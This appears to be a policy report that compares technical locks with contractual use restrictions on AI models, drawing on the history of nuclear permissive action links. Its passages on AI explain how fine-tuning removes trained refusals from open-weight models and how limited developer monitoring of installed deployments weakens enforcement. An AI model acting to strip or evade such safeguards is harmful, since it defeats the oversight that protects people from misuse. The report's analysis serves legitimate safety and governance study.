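# Technical locks and contractual promises as ways to restrict dangerous uses of AI

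## Two ways to restrict a use, and how to compare them

A developer who lets other people use a powerful AI model will usually want to prevent some uses, and can try to do so in two ways. A technical lock is built into the system and makes a forbidden use fail. A contractual promise is the user's agreement not to use the model in certain ways, and the developer can go to court if the user breaks it. The choice is older than AI. A car-hire firm that wants its customers to drive slowly can fit a speed limiter to the van or put a limit in the rental agreement. The United States has for decades used a technical lock on nuclear weapons, coded devices called permissive action links that keep people from arming them without authority. In 2026, the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over two contractual limits on the use of Anthropic's model, Claude.

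In a hypothetical case, a developer supplies a language model to a firm that screens tenants for landlords. The firm wants to use it to summarise applications and draft letters. The developer is happy to allow this, but does not want the firm to build profiles of applicants from their social media accounts.

To impose the restriction as a lock, the developer could train the model to refuse such requests, or add a filter that scans each request and blocks anything that looks like profiling. An employee who asks for a profile gets nothing, even if she has never read the contract. To impose it as a promise, the developer puts a line in the acceptable-use policy, the list of permitted and forbidden uses that a customer accepts along with the service. The same employee then gets her profile, but the developer can close the account or sue if it finds out.

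A technical lock is less precise than a contract. A filter can use little more than the text of a request, while a contract can make exceptions for consent or purpose, such as when an applicant asks the firm to check what strangers can find out about him. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, includes an example of this problem. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

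Most developers use both technical locks and contractual promises. The same ruling describes three layers in the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes the model's behaviour, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept.

### Who holds the weights

The value of a lock depends heavily on where the model runs. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and further train the model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts in its house style. The same procedure can undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that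 fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can erode that training unintentionally.

In a hosted deployment, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to its servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a customer's access and discontinue the model. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model, but only through an interface the host provides.

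An installed copy runs on the customer's own systems, which suits organisations that are not allowed to send sensitive data elsewhere. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of Google's offer. In the "connected" version, Google manages the software on the customer's hardware. The "air-gapped" version has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies. Amazon's cloud business has now followed. On 3 December, *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Amazon was bringing Anthropic and OpenAI models into customers' own data centres.

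A hospital might own the server that runs a model and still be unable to read the model's weights or retrain it. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* points to ways of protecting the weights while the model is running, including attestation, in which a chip issues a signed report stating which software it is running. The developer may have no access to the model either. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* describes a March 2026 hearing at which Anthropic's lawyer told the court that once Claude is running on government systems, the company cannot alter its functions or anyone's access to it. The government's lawyer did not dispute this.

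An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall the copies. Takedowns by platforms such as Hugging Face deter many casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release. However, Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Developers can still attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes such terms as challenging to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore.

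| | Hosted | Installed | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | On the developer's servers | On the customer's premises, sometimes shielded from the customer | On any computer whose owner downloads them |
| Who can retrain the model | The developer, and customers through tools it offers | The developer if it has a connection; the customer if it can read the weights | Anyone with the hardware and skill |
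| Who sees the requests | The developer | The customer, and the developer only if the system reports back | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can end access | The developer | The customer, and the developer only if it kept a way in | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

### Four questions to ask of a restriction

One way to compare two restrictions is to ask who can lift each one, who can detect a breach, whether the restriction acts before or after the forbidden use, and what happens if the possessor refuses to comply. The possessor is whoever physically holds or runs the restricted thing, whether or not they legally own it.

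The key-holder is whoever can release, change or withdraw the permission that a lock enforces. When the tenant-screening firm uses a hosted model, the developer is the key-holder. If the firm downloads open weights instead, there is no separate key-holder, because the firm can train away a restriction that the developer trained in. Promises have a rough equivalent, since the developer can waive the clause about profiling but the firm cannot waive it alone.

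A developer most needs to see how its model is used when the restriction is a promise, since it cannot sue over a breach it doesn't know about. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, is an extreme case of poor visibility. Its monitor records risk scores for prompts, but according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The court called the usage policy for Department of War work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce the policy by technical means or directly observe how the department uses the model, so it would have to learn of a breach from the department itself, a whistleblower or the press.

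Locks mostly act before a forbidden use and promises mostly after it, with some exceptions. A host that reads its logs and then bans a customer is using technical means after the fact, and a court can issue an injunction in advance. The timing matters because some harms have no remedy. Compensation can help an applicant who loses a flat over an improper profile, but not someone who dies in an attack. Even where money would help, whoever broke the promise may not have enough. The economist Gary Becker made this point about fines, arguing that a legal system cannot rely on them alone when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay.

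Finally, suppose the firm announces that it will build the profiles anyway. A host can block the requests the same day. A developer with only a promise needs a court that will rule in its favour and can make the firm obey. Enforcing the promise this way is expensive but realistic against a small company. It is much less realistic against a government that can claim immunity or change the law, or against an unidentified user.

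### The deterrence condition

Whether a possessor would in fact go ahead depends on what they stand to gain and lose, and the economics of law enforcement offers a simple way to set this out. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 article, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the person's utility function, the expected utility is

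EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

For a possessor who cares only about the average money outcome, this shrinks to Y − pf. Now let B be the gain from the forbidden use, over and above the best permitted alternative, and C the cost of getting past the lock, so that Y = B − C. Let L be the loss that follows when someone finds and punishes the breach. The forbidden use pays if B − C − pL is above zero. The possessor therefore holds back when

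C + pL > B.

The lock supplies C and the promise supplies pL. Becker listed locks with alarms and doormen as private spending against crime, and his model has no separate term for them. It treats such spending as a way to raise the chance of conviction. But he counted offenders' time and equipment among the real costs of crime, and C is a cost of that kind.

The figures in the following table are all invented. The lock costs $5,000 to get past in every row.

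| Possessor | B | p | L | C + pL | What stops the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | $1,000 | 0 | any | $5,000 | The lock |
| Company | $50,000 | 10% | $2 million | $205,000 | The promise |
| State agency | $100 million | 10% | $1 million | $105,000 | Neither |

A contract does not deter the anonymous user, because nobody will find them. A lock does, because they will not spend $5,000 breaking it to gain $1,000, but only while breaking it stays expensive. Tse and colleagues note that someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can pass the result on to any number of people. The first person pays C, and everyone after that pays only the cost of a download. A host, by contrast, can repair the lock for all its customers at once, so that they must pay C again to break it.

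The company would readily spend $5,000 to break the lock, but an expected loss of $200,000 in court deters it. It holds back only if p is above 2.5 per cent without the lock, or 2.25 per cent with it, so the lock makes little difference. Visibility matters a lot, because p could easily drop below 2.25 per cent if the company moves the model to a disconnected server in its own basement, and then neither restriction would stop it.

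In the table, the state agency has a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million, which may overstate the court's power. At the same probability, the loss would have to be about $1 billion for the law alone to deter the agency, and getting past the lock would have to cost more than $100 million for the lock alone to deter it.

The hardest quantity in the condition to estimate is p. In *Deterrence*, Nagin treats the certainty of punishment as the product of several probabilities, one for each stage of the legal process. For the company, a 10 per cent chance might mean that the developer notices half of all breaches, can prove half of those, and takes 40 per cent of the provable ones to judgment. If the developer never notices breaches, p is zero, however good its lawyers are.

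Evidence from criminal justice suggests that raising p deters more than raising L, although the formula treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 million as equal to a 10 per cent chance of losing $2 million. Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows. Of the five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing, three found no deterrent effect from harsher penalties. A fourth, on California's "three strikes" law, found arrest rates about 20 per cent lower among people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious offence. The fifth found that the threat of a short but near-certain spell in jail was a powerful reason to pay an overdue fine. Nagin thinks certainty matters more partly because an arrest can lose someone friends and standing, whatever the sentence. Companies also have reputations to lose, so for them L includes customers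 who leave after a newspaper story. This research covers individuals and mostly ordinary crime, so it applies only loosely to software licences. Still, it suggests that a developer with a weak promise would do better to improve its chances of noticing a breach than to write a larger penalty into the contract.

The condition also leaves out habit, conscience and error. People act on what they believe p to be, which may be far from its true value. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review for a US defence research project, cites a publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell, then returned to their old level as drivers realised that the risk of detection was still low. Tyler also reports an estimate that a risk below about 30 per cent has little or no effect on behaviour. If that applied to companies, the company in the table might ignore its 10 per cent risk. But Tyler also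 finds that deterrence works on offences that people commit for money, as the company would.

People's sense of obligation mostly strengthens the case for contractual promises. Plenty of people keep their word even when p is zero, and Tyler found that people's belief in an authority's right to make rules influences their compliance more than fear of punishment does. A customer who thinks the developer's limits are reasonable may therefore comply without any threat, but an agency that thinks a vendor has no right to limit it will feel no such duty. Tyler also cites work by economists and psychologists suggesting that a sanction can displace people's moral reasons for keeping a rule, so that they come to treat a fine as a price. A contract that sets a fixed sum for each breach could have this effect.

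A lock can also stop the misuse of one developer's model without preventing the harm. Becker observed that offenders can substitute one victim for another. Similarly, an anonymous user who meets a $5,000 lock on one model may switch to a model without a lock and use that to cause the same harm.

### The delay test

So far this section has considered only what it costs to break a lock. Breaking one also takes time, so a lock that will certainly fail in the end can still prevent the forbidden use if someone steps in first. Engineers who design protection for nuclear facilities use this idea. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon 2013), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls it the "principle of timely detection", which requires the response time to be shorter than the time the intruder still needs after the first detection.

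A US Defense Department design manual, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), gives an example in which an intruder takes 8 to 10 seconds to climb a fence, crosses open ground at 10 feet a second, spends one to two minutes on an outer door and two to four on a hardened inner door, and then needs three minutes inside. The nominal total is 8 minutes and 39 seconds. Suppose the guards need five minutes to arrive after an alarm, a figure that is not in the manual. With a sensor on the fence, they arrive about three and a half minutes before the intruder has finished. With the same doors but only a motion detector in the inner room, they arrive two minutes too late. Aragon's slides show the three ways such a system fails: late detection, too little delay and a slow response.

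The test applies to AI fairly directly. Suppose the tenant-screening firm would need a week of trial and error to get its profiles past a host's filter, and the host reviews suspicious accounts every two days. The firm could beat the filter, but it would lose its account first. With downloaded weights, the same week of work would succeed, because the developer would receive no alarm and could not switch off the copy even if it did. A copy installed on a customer's disconnected system falls in between. The customer's security staff may catch a rogue employee in time, but they don't protect the developer against the customer itself.

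Friction is the cost and delay that a lock imposes on a possessor who can eventually get past it. A lock is merely friction when C + pL is less than B, so the possessor has reason to go ahead, and the possessor can finish before anyone detects and stops the attempt. Whether a lock is friction therefore depends on the possessor. The $5,000 lock is a barrier to the anonymous user but merely friction to the state agency, unless the agency is working on the developer's servers and the developer is both watching and willing to cut it off.

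## How permissive action links control nuclear weapons

Around 1960, of all the forces that held American nuclear weapons, those of allied countries worried Washington most. The United States had placed nuclear weapons on bases across Western Europe because it feared a massive Soviet tank attack and could not find the political support for an army large enough to stop one. The weapons remained American by law, but on many bases the pilots and missile crews who would use them belonged to the host country, and only a few American guards stood between them and the warheads. The permissive action link, or PAL, took over part of the guards' job by preventing a weapon from arming until someone entered a code, which a higher headquarters could withhold.

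### American custody on allied bases

In the first years after the Second World War, a physical arrangement kept nuclear weapons under civilian control. According to *The President and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016), the military held the non-nuclear parts and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the nuclear parts, so neither could use a bomb without the other. Sealed weapons, which keep all the parts together, ended this arrangement. By the end of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency in January 1961, the military held 90 per cent of the weapons. Eisenhower had also given several commanders advance authority to use them, in case Soviet tanks attacked and there was no time to call Washington.

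Nuclear weapons abroad also raised a legal problem. According to General Maxwell Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy*, the executive branch accepted that the president could not transfer nuclear weapons to an ally in peacetime without a treaty or an agreement that both houses of Congress had approved. The allies therefore owned the aircraft and missiles, while American personnel kept custody of the warheads.

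Thor missiles in Britain and Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey had dual-key control, so an American officer and an officer of the host country both had to act before a launch. Hosts also wanted a veto. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the Italian government asked for "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory. But each side has a veto only while it keeps its own key, and a host that overpowers the American officer has both keys.

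Control was weaker over aircraft on alert, some of which stood on the runway with the bomb already loaded and an allied pilot at the controls. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising Congress, is said to have asked a young American sentry at a German airfield how he would stop such a pilot from taking off without permission. The sentry answered that he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

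Agnew was travelling with members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress and inspected NATO bases in late 1960. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, described their findings to General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe, at a closed session (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). Holifield said that the United States had only "token custody" of some weapons and that its possession of them had become a "fiction". He feared sabotage, espionage and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which officers of an unstable ally would seize the weapons on their soil. He worried most about France, where gunmen had just fired on President de Gaulle's car, because he did not know who might take power if the next attempt succeeded. Senator Wallace Bennett added that local pressure could weaken custody until there was "nothing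 much left but a paper".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, found custody and control satisfactory in a 1961 paper, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, OpEdNews' reprint of the National Security Archive's notes on the documents. The paper's tone suggested to John Pender, a State Department lawyer, that units in the field would use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president. If he was right, both American and allied units needed watching.

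### Kennedy's order of June 1962

The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes an order from President John F. Kennedy, dated 6 April 1961, on protecting nuclear weapons in Europe against unauthorised use. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy doubted whether the existing controls "actually conformed to law", and he stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were under way. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that by 1 May 1962 he had decided to resume sending them.

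Five weeks later, President Kennedy ordered the locks in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached technical review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force. Wiesner thought existing measures had already achieved at least part of the first aim. The last required further work on weapons that would destroy themselves if anyone tried to get around the lock.

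Wiesner asked what the best available equipment could do and how soon the Atomic Energy Commission could install it, without choosing among these aims. Most aircraft bombs and longer-range warheads would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Others would get mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. The Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that might be stationed close to the enemy, would get no lock for the time being because its size made one very hard to fit. Wiesner then set out five programmes for Kennedy to choose from.

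| Programme | Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | The above, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except on American systems in Britain | March 1964 | About $15 million |
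| V | The above, plus American systems in Britain and carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth. Some later histories are about right that the work cost $23 million, but wrong that it was finished by September 1962. The administration was still asking Congress for the money when Holifield met Lemnitzer on 18 September 1962. In March 1963 the National Security Council tried to speed up the programme with its *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). A July 1964 letter from the Department of Defense (1964) includes a revised installation schedule with requirements running to 1966, so the programme evidently also missed Wiesner's target of August 1964.

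Officials also disagreed about which weapons should have locks. Holifield's committee had proposed them for weapons that foreigners might seize. It objected to locks on weapons aboard American ships, where it saw no benefit and thought they might cause delay in wartime. Officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon had argued for treating all NATO nuclear forces alike. Holifield objected to this in principle because Congress had asked for a separate judgement on each ally. Kennedy's order still covered both American and allied forces, and so also addressed Pender's worry about American units.

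### What a PAL does

To its user, a permissive action link (PAL) works like the lock on a phone in that it accepts or rejects a code, but the user must get the code from someone else. Suppose the president decides to use a locked bomb held by a squadron in Europe. The order travels down the chain of command, and the people who receive it check that it is genuine. They then obtain the code for the bomb's PAL, and the crew can arm the weapon only after that code is entered.

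The codes the president uses to authorise a nuclear attack are separate from the codes that open a PAL. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, explains that the authorisation codes are held on the card the president carries and in the briefcase known as the football, while the air force keeps the PAL codes at its bases in encrypted form. People decide whether an order is real, and the device separately checks only whether the code is correct. Anyone with the right code can therefore open it, including a thief, but a loyal crew cannot if its message never arrives.

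The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) states that opening a permissive action link takes two different codes, entered at the same time or close together, so that nobody can arm a weapon alone. The people who manage the codes usually change them on a regular schedule.

PALs became more capable over time. The published lists give five lettered categories and skip the letter E.

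| Category | Length of code | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Three digits at first, later more | Mechanical combination lock; on later versions two people could each hold part of the combination |
| A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch, used on missiles |
| B | Four digits | Accepts a code on the ground or from the cockpit; later versions lock after too many wrong codes until someone resets them |
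| C | Six digits | Accepts a single code; locks after too many wrong ones |
| D | Six digits | Accepts several codes with different functions; locks after too many wrong ones |
| F | Twelve digits | As D, with a much longer code |

Bellovin lists separate codes for arming different groups of weapons, so a president could release one group and leave the rest locked. With a single code for the whole stockpile, releasing one weapon would mean giving out the code for all of them. Bellovin also lists codes for testing a device, giving it a new code or disarming the weapon.

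A limit on wrong codes can make a short code safer than a longer one without a limit. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes. Someone who could try one every ten seconds (an invented rate) would get through all of them in about 28 hours. Six digits would take them 116 days, and twelve digits more than 300,000 years. But if the lock shuts after ten wrong codes (also an invented figure), a person guessing at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the four-digit lock, however long they keep the weapon.

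An early PAL that allowed unlimited attempts at the code could only delay a patient person who held the weapon, but that could be enough. If American troops could retake an air base within a day, a lock that held for a day would usually suffice. Bellovin reports that recent PALs permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, so they do not depend on troops arriving in time.

### Why a PAL is hard to get around

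The designers of PALs had to stop people from bypassing the lock as well as from guessing the code. The device must therefore interrupt something that every use of the weapon needs. Bellovin draws a lesson from this for computer security, which is to find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it. A lock on the bunker is not enough, because a thief can blow a hole in the wall, and neither is a lock on the aircraft, because a thief can move the bomb to another aircraft.

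Bellovin's second principle is that the vital secret must not be inside the device. Someone who captures a weapon has time to study its lock, so taking the lock apart must not reveal how to arm the weapon. In the terms of this report, the possessor and the key-holder must be different people in different places. The drawback is that security then depends on keeping the codes safe, and people can be careless with them. Jimmy Carter's authorisation codes once went to the dry cleaner, and the FBI accidentally took Ronald Reagan's after he was shot.

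Someone who holds a weapon and has time and tools may try to bypass the lock instead of guessing the code. Wiesner wrote in 1962 that only self-destruction would fully stop them. According to Stein and Feaver's history, *Assuring control of nuclear weapons* (1987), scientists at the Livermore laboratory had already given up on an indestructible lock in 1961. They worked instead on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL, and by 1964 they had shown that this was possible. Category D and F PALs include this feature. After tampering, the weapon has to go back to the factory for reassembly.

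This changes the possessor's calculation. The deterrence condition, C + pL > B, assumes that an attempt to get past the lock will succeed. If it succeeds only with probability s, the possessor holds back when

C + pL > sB.

A stronger ordinary lock raises the cost of seizing and using a weapon, but a rich state can pay it. A weapon that ruins itself under attack lowers the chance of success, and money helps only if it can raise that chance. If the chance is one in a thousand, even a weapon worth $1 billion to its captor justifies spending no more than $1 million on the attempt. There may then be little reason to seize the weapon. In 1961, Pender pointed out that a lock could not stop an ally from taking a weapon, but thought it would probably remove the main motive.

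Outsiders cannot know how small s really is. According to Stein and Feaver, experts believed in 1987 that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate a weapon with one of the later PALs without the code. Bellovin thinks it was possible, though difficult, to bypass the early types. Some of them carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual, but these would do little to stop someone who had it. He found no sign that category F PALs could be bypassed, but he has never had a security clearance and admits that he knows nothing definite about how PALs work inside. The best evidence would be a hostile expert's failed attack on a modern PAL, but there is no public record of one.

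Refusals trained into an open-weight model have none of these properties. Removing them with further training requires no secret from the developer, and the model is usually still useful afterwards.

### Accidents are a different problem

Nuclear weapons also contain safety devices, which people often confuse with PALs. These devices keep a weapon from detonating in a fire, crash or lightning strike. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a barrier that keeps stray electrical energy away from the parts that could set the weapon off, and components that fail early under heat or shock, disabling the weapon before the barrier can give way. Sensors also check that the weapon has undergone the motion of a real delivery.

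These safety features protect against accidents, so they don't depend on secrecy. One device opens only for a particular signal that an accident is unlikely to produce, and Bellovin notes that the signal's pattern is not secret. A PAL's code must stay secret because publishing it would defeat the lock.

A weapon can be extremely safe in a plane crash and still do nothing to stop a trained crew that has decided to use it. Similarly, a child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle protects a toddler very well but doesn't stop an adult, who can follow the instructions on the lid. Before PALs, this was more or less the situation with the weapons on the European bases.

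Both kinds of device must leave the weapon working when the president wants it to work. The military's case against PALs centred on this requirement.

### The military's objections

Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee that the locks were useful in certain areas, but that a device "hurried through" could in effect disarm American forces. He worried less about the mechanism than about communications, which he said would be tenuous in a nuclear war. An explosion might destroy a headquarters before it had sent the codes, leaving soldiers in the field with weapons they could not use. This was a reasonable fear in 1962. Holifield replied that his committee had found one base relying on ordinary commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

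Wiesner had already answered part of this objection. He wrote that the locks were simple and that it was by then generally agreed that they would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. Any system of control needs a way to send an order to fire, and the same channel can carry a code. If that still seemed too risky, the president could give the codes to the American officers guarding the weapons, which would restore the existing state of readiness.

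The last of these answers, giving out the codes in a crisis, restores readiness by removing the control, and a crisis is when Wiesner's third aim, stopping troops from using weapons without authority, matters most. The lock restrains whoever has the weapon only as long as the key-holder is willing to risk withholding the code. Lemnitzer called this a dilemma between adequate control and sufficient flexibility. Improving the device doesn't remove the dilemma, but better communications ease it, because a headquarters that is sure it can reach its units can hold on to the codes for longer.

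Bellovin writes that officers also resented the locks' implication that anyone might need protection from the American military. The name added to the resentment, since early versions used "prohibited" or "prescribed" instead of "permissive". Holifield was still saying "Prescribed Action Link" at the hearing in September 1962. Yet some senior officers doubted their own colleagues. One general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, later recalled worrying that Power "was not stable" and could launch the force under certain conditions.

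In Bellovin's account, the generals came to accept the locks because locked weapons could be placed further forward. Soviet troops who overran a position near the front line might be able to use any unlocked weapons they captured, so commanders had a reason to keep such weapons well back, where they were slower to use. A lock would make a captured weapon far less useful to the enemy, so commanders could spread their weapons out and place them closer to the likely fighting. This advantage probably explains the generals' change of mind better than any argument about trust.

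The locks did not address two dangers. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, points out that American safeguards concentrate on preventing use before the president has authorised it. Once he has approved a limited strike, troops need freedom to adapt, and the danger of an unauthorised launch increases. PALs also do not restrain the president. Wellerstein argues that the system exists to guarantee that the president, and nobody else, can order a nuclear attack. He suggests that the technology could require a second person's approval, but that person might be dead or might refuse, so the threat to retaliate would become less credible.

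### A slow rollout

Wiesner had expected the European programme to take a little over two years, but it took much longer. In 1974, during the crisis between Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many of the smaller battlefield weapons still had no PAL. Bellovin reports that the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over American weapons that year. Holifield had feared something close to this in 1960, and some of the weapons he had wanted to protect still had no locks. The armed forces took about two more years to fit PALs to the remaining weapons.

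In 1981, according to Bellovin, half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended in 1962 as an interim measure. Most of the category A devices were gone by 1987.

The US long-range missile programme proceeded separately. In *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the Department of Defense postponed a decision until a feasibility study was ready. The air force later fitted code controls to these missiles, though it is disputed whether the code was really secret.

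The navy was the last service to adopt use controls. Bellovin dates the system on its submarine missiles to 1997 at the latest, 35 years after Kennedy's order. The navy had practical reasons to wait. No ally shares custody of a missile on an American submarine, and an enemy would find it very hard to capture one. Communications are also worst under water. Bellovin gives a rate of one bit per minute for the very low-frequency messages that reach a submerged boat, so even a short code takes a long time to arrive. Lemnitzer's fear that a crew would never receive the code is therefore most plausible for submarines. Instead of locks, the navy relied on procedures that required much of the crew to take part in a launch.

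Money does not explain the delay in Europe, since the full programme was supposed to cost $23.4 million, which Wiesner called relatively small. An order to fit locks also did not settle how secure they had to be, and the statistics counted combination locks whether or not they could withstand a foreign army.

### The Soviet alternative

In 1971 the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union. Each side stood to gain from better locks on the other's weapons, because it would have suffered from an unauthorised launch. The Soviets declined. They preferred "people watching people who watched still other people", a phrase that Bellovin quotes. The military, the KGB security service and a political officer shared control of the weapons.

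Human watchers have some advantages over a coded device. A political officer can ask why the order has come and notice that a colleague is drunk, and there is no coded message to lose. The weakness is that all the watchers are in the same place and exposed to the same pressures. Suppose each of three officers has a one in ten chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all three join is one in a thousand. But a coup that divides the country may draw in all three together, and then the chance is closer to one in ten. An attacker can also shoot the watchers. A PAL code held in a distant capital is safe from both threats because nobody at the base knows it.

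The United States and the Soviet Union both combined people and devices. American weapons had guards and a two-person rule as well as locks, though American submarines relied for decades on little but their crews. The Soviet Union relied on watchers at first, but when it broke up in 1991, the missiles left in Ukraine depended on codes and a command system that Moscow controlled.

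## What happened when possessors resisted nuclear locks

A nuclear lock is tested hardest when the people who hold the weapon don't want the lock. US Air Force missile commanders saw locks as an obstacle. In 1974, two NATO allies that hosted American nuclear weapons, some without locks, came close to war. Ukraine inherited thousands of weapons in 1991 that Moscow still controlled, and Pakistan later distrusted American locks for its own arsenal. Each outcome depended on who held the key and what the possessor wanted, and often on guards or diplomacy as well.

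### Eight zeros on the Minuteman panels

The Minuteman is a long-range nuclear missile kept in underground silos in the United States. The first ones entered service during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the force grew to 1,000. Strategic Air Command, which ran the air force's long-range bombers and missiles, kept crews on duty in underground launch centres. To fire, a crew had to enable its missiles, so that they would accept a launch command, and then turn its keys. Requiring a code to enable the missiles would stop a crew from firing on its own initiative, unless the crew already had the code.

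Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer until 1974 who later founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that every crew had the unlock code. By his account, Strategic Air Command set the locks to 00000000, and the launch checklist required crews to check that no digit other than zero had been dialled in. The command worried far less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks delaying an authorised one. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, told Blair that he had personally seen to the installation of the locks. When he heard about the zeros, he said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

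Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered weapons for NATO, not missiles in American silos, though some retellings treat the zeros as defiance of it. Blair himself accused the air force of violating the spirit of the order, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether the story was true, the air force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Blair (2015), who quotes the wording as "enable or launch", responded using the air force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the eight switches on the enabling panel were normally set to zero, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. The manuals went back to 1962, but the 1978 edition was the first to mention an unlock code. By then, Strategic Air Command had fitted new panels, and crews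 had to enter a code that arrived with the launch order.

The air force's denial about the zeros is narrow. It leaves open what the panels showed, and it may be literally true, because nobody has fired a Minuteman in war and so in one sense nobody has "used" any wartime code. In the 1973 manual, the enabling switch releases a "secure code" to a second panel, so perhaps the equipment stored the real code and the zeros were just the resting position of the dials. Blair would then be wrong about the digits, but still right on the more important point that a crew could enable its missiles without hearing from anyone. The air force disputed that too. According to Blair, it told Congress that crews needed an outside code in the 1970s as well as in later decades, and did not mention the 1977 change.

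The best evidence for Blair's side is Strategic Air Command's own declassified history for 1977, which he quotes. It describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and so end their "independent launch capability", which implies that the centres held the code. The command wrote this history at the time, long before the dispute about zeros began. The evidence for the 1960s is weaker, since Blair did not serve then and relies on the absence of unlock codes from the older manuals.

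Before 1977, the people who possessed the weapons also held the keys to them. The safeguard against a rogue officer was that a second officer had to take part in any launch. Blair thinks this safeguard was weaker than it looked, because crews violated the two-person rule by sleeping on duty and the air force ignored the violations.

Blair has given two accounts of why the command changed its mind and installed a real lock after fifteen years without one. In 2004 he stressed his own campaign, which included letters to the air force and a 1977 article on the threat from terrorists. In 2015 he said that Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by cutting the number of crews. The remaining officers would be on duty more often, so it proposed to let one of the two officers on a shift nap, and it needed something to replace the second officer's oversight. The 1977 history supports the 2015 account,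 since it describes the new panels as a way to prevent an unauthorised launch while one officer slept.

The missile crews no longer supply their own codes. The codes come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, which now runs the missiles.

McNamara's mistake was easy to make, because the locks were installed and an inspector would have found a panel with eight dials and a checklist that mentioned them. Nobody at McNamara's level seems to have asked whether a crew could still enable a missile without outside help. An AI developer has a similar problem if it installs a filter on a customer's premises and lets the customer's staff choose the settings. The developer can confirm that the filter is running and still not know whether it blocks anything.

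### Greece and Turkey in 1974

On 15 July 1974, the military government in Greece organised a coup in Cyprus, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey both belonged to NATO and had American nuclear weapons on their soil. American troops had custody of the weapons, but many of the smaller weapons in the US arsenal still had no PAL, so custody was their only protection.

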